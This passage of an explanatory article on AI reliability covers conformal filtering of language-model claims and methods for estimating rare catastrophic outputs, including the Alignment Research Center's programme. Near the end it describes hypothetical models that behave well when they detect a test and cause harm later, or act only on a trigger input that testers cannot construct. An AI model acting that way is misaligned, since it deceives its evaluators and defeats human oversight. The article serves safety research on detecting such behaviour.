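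The simplest useful class gives each topic its own constant. If the topics are the tropical disease and everything else, the filter succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each, and so on any mixture of the two. It succeeds at the same rate in a clinic whose patients ask about the disease 100,000 times as often as other people. The guarantee would not cover a shift within a topic, such as towards questions about infected children, unless the class also had a function for those questions.

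The method uses regression to compute a cut-off for each input, rather than using a single number for all of them. It fits a function from the chosen class to the 90th percentile of the examples' cut-offs, so the filter is stricter on inputs where the model makes more mistakes. With separate topics, this is close to calibrating each topic alone.

Each topic then needs its own examples. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the simple method of sorted cut-offs needs at least 9 examples per topic, and with fewer it has to delete everything. If the disease comes up in one prompt in a thousand, finding 9 examples takes about 9,000 random prompts. The 90 per cent is also an average over the possible sets of 9 examples. With any one developer's set, there is a 13 per cent chance that the true success rate on the disease is below 80 per cent.

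Cherian and colleagues tested their method on short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They counted a filtered biography as an error if it contained more than three false claims. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single cut-off, the error rate was higher for people whose pages had fewer views. With the new method, the error rate stayed close to its target for both famous and obscure people, but the method kept fewer claims about obscure people, on whom the model was less reliable.

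On medical questions, the filter had to remove every unsupported claim with 90 per cent probability. With a standard score, it kept only 24 per cent of claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39 per cent by training a better combination of scores, but the filter still removed most of the text, so they also let the promised probability vary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent guarantee required deleting nearly everything, whereas a 63 per cent guarantee kept almost the whole answer. The stated probabilities, mostly between 50 and 85 per cent, were well calibrated. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers given a 70 per cent guarantee contained no unsupported claims. A 63 per cent guarantee may not reassure a patient much, but stating it is more honest than giving the answer with no probability.

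In the medical experiment, a claim counted as right if GPT-3.5-Turbo itself labelled it as supported by a reference answer, and other language models had written some of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with those labels. It also fails under concept shift, for example if doctors change their advice about the vaccine.

### Estimating the chance of a disaster

Neither proofs nor filters help much against a single catastrophic action that almost never occurs. The usual precaution is adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on whatever they find. Christiano illustrates its weakness by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. One searcher would then need 34 years to find the 30th, but a million users dividing the search would find it in 18 minutes.

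The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of such failures without finding any of them. It assumes a catastrophe detector C, a program that gives 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 if not. The goal is to estimate

probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for inputs x drawn from D

where M(x) is the model's action on input x. Suppose that C gives 1 only if 20 separate features of the model's internal state are all active, and that each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). No amount of sampling would ever produce an example, but measuring each feature separately takes only a few thousand inputs.

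Even a rough estimate could distinguish a harmless system from one that behaves well whenever it detects a test and causes harm later. The Alignment Research Center is especially concerned about the second kind. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour in tests would be tiny but still far higher than that of a harmless system, which would have to produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident.

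The independence assumption can make the estimate wrong. Take a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and whose second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree. The true probability of agreement is 1. A method that models one layer at a time, and doesn't account for the repeated function, treats the results as two independent coin tosses and estimates 0.5. Accurate estimation for arbitrary networks is also NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimates can still be good enough to detect deliberate harm, because the training process that produced the behaviour must have left information about it. This has not been shown, and nobody yet knows how to build the detector.

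### Experiments on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods in cases where the true probability could be measured. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight simple distributions of random text. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that a particular token is the model's first choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often this happened, and chose tokens with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling usually finds no examples and gives an estimate of zero.

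Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change with density ratios. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a billion, and the new distribution makes the inputs that cause it 10 million times likelier. The event then occurs in 1 per cent of runs, or about 655 times. Each occurrence is weighted by one ten-millionth, so the estimate is one in a billion. This works only if the method can find inputs that cause the event.

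The alternative, which is closer to the Alignment Research Center's programme, extrapolates from ordinary inputs. It splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the event requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs twice in the sample but the two never occur together, the estimate is (2/65,536)², or about one in a billion. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case the true probability may be very different.

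Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. This was disappointing for the programme because importance sampling, like adversarial training, has to find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it could let a developer train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure that nobody has found.

They compared the methods with an error measure that is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

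They also propose a new method that reaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of internal states pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for nine stages, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but no stage estimates a probability smaller than one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, this method beat the best earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more heavily, the earlier method can do better because it tends to exaggerate the risk, so a safety inspector might reasonably prefer it. The new method also relies on a fitted model of the internal states, so it gives an estimate rather than a proven upper limit.

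These experiments all use tiny models and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies a more realistic case, estimating the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a given prompt will be harmful. The method alters the model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and corrects for the change with density ratios. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing a harmful one. The estimate applies only to that prompt, so a developer has to repeat the work for every prompt of interest.

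An estimate over many prompts depends on D, so covariate shift affects it like any other average. If the probability of a disaster is 10^(−15) under D, and no input is more than 1,000 times likelier in use, the probability in use is at most 10^(−12). A very low probability under D can therefore keep the risk low even after a considerable shift, unless the shift introduces inputs that D excludes. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening D by adding noise to training inputs, or by including everything that a team of testers might try, however improbable. It acknowledges that this will not catch every case. A harmful system could cause a disaster only when it receives one particular input that the testers cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone might solve later. If D gives that input a probability of zero, even a perfect estimate of the risk under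 D could be zero.
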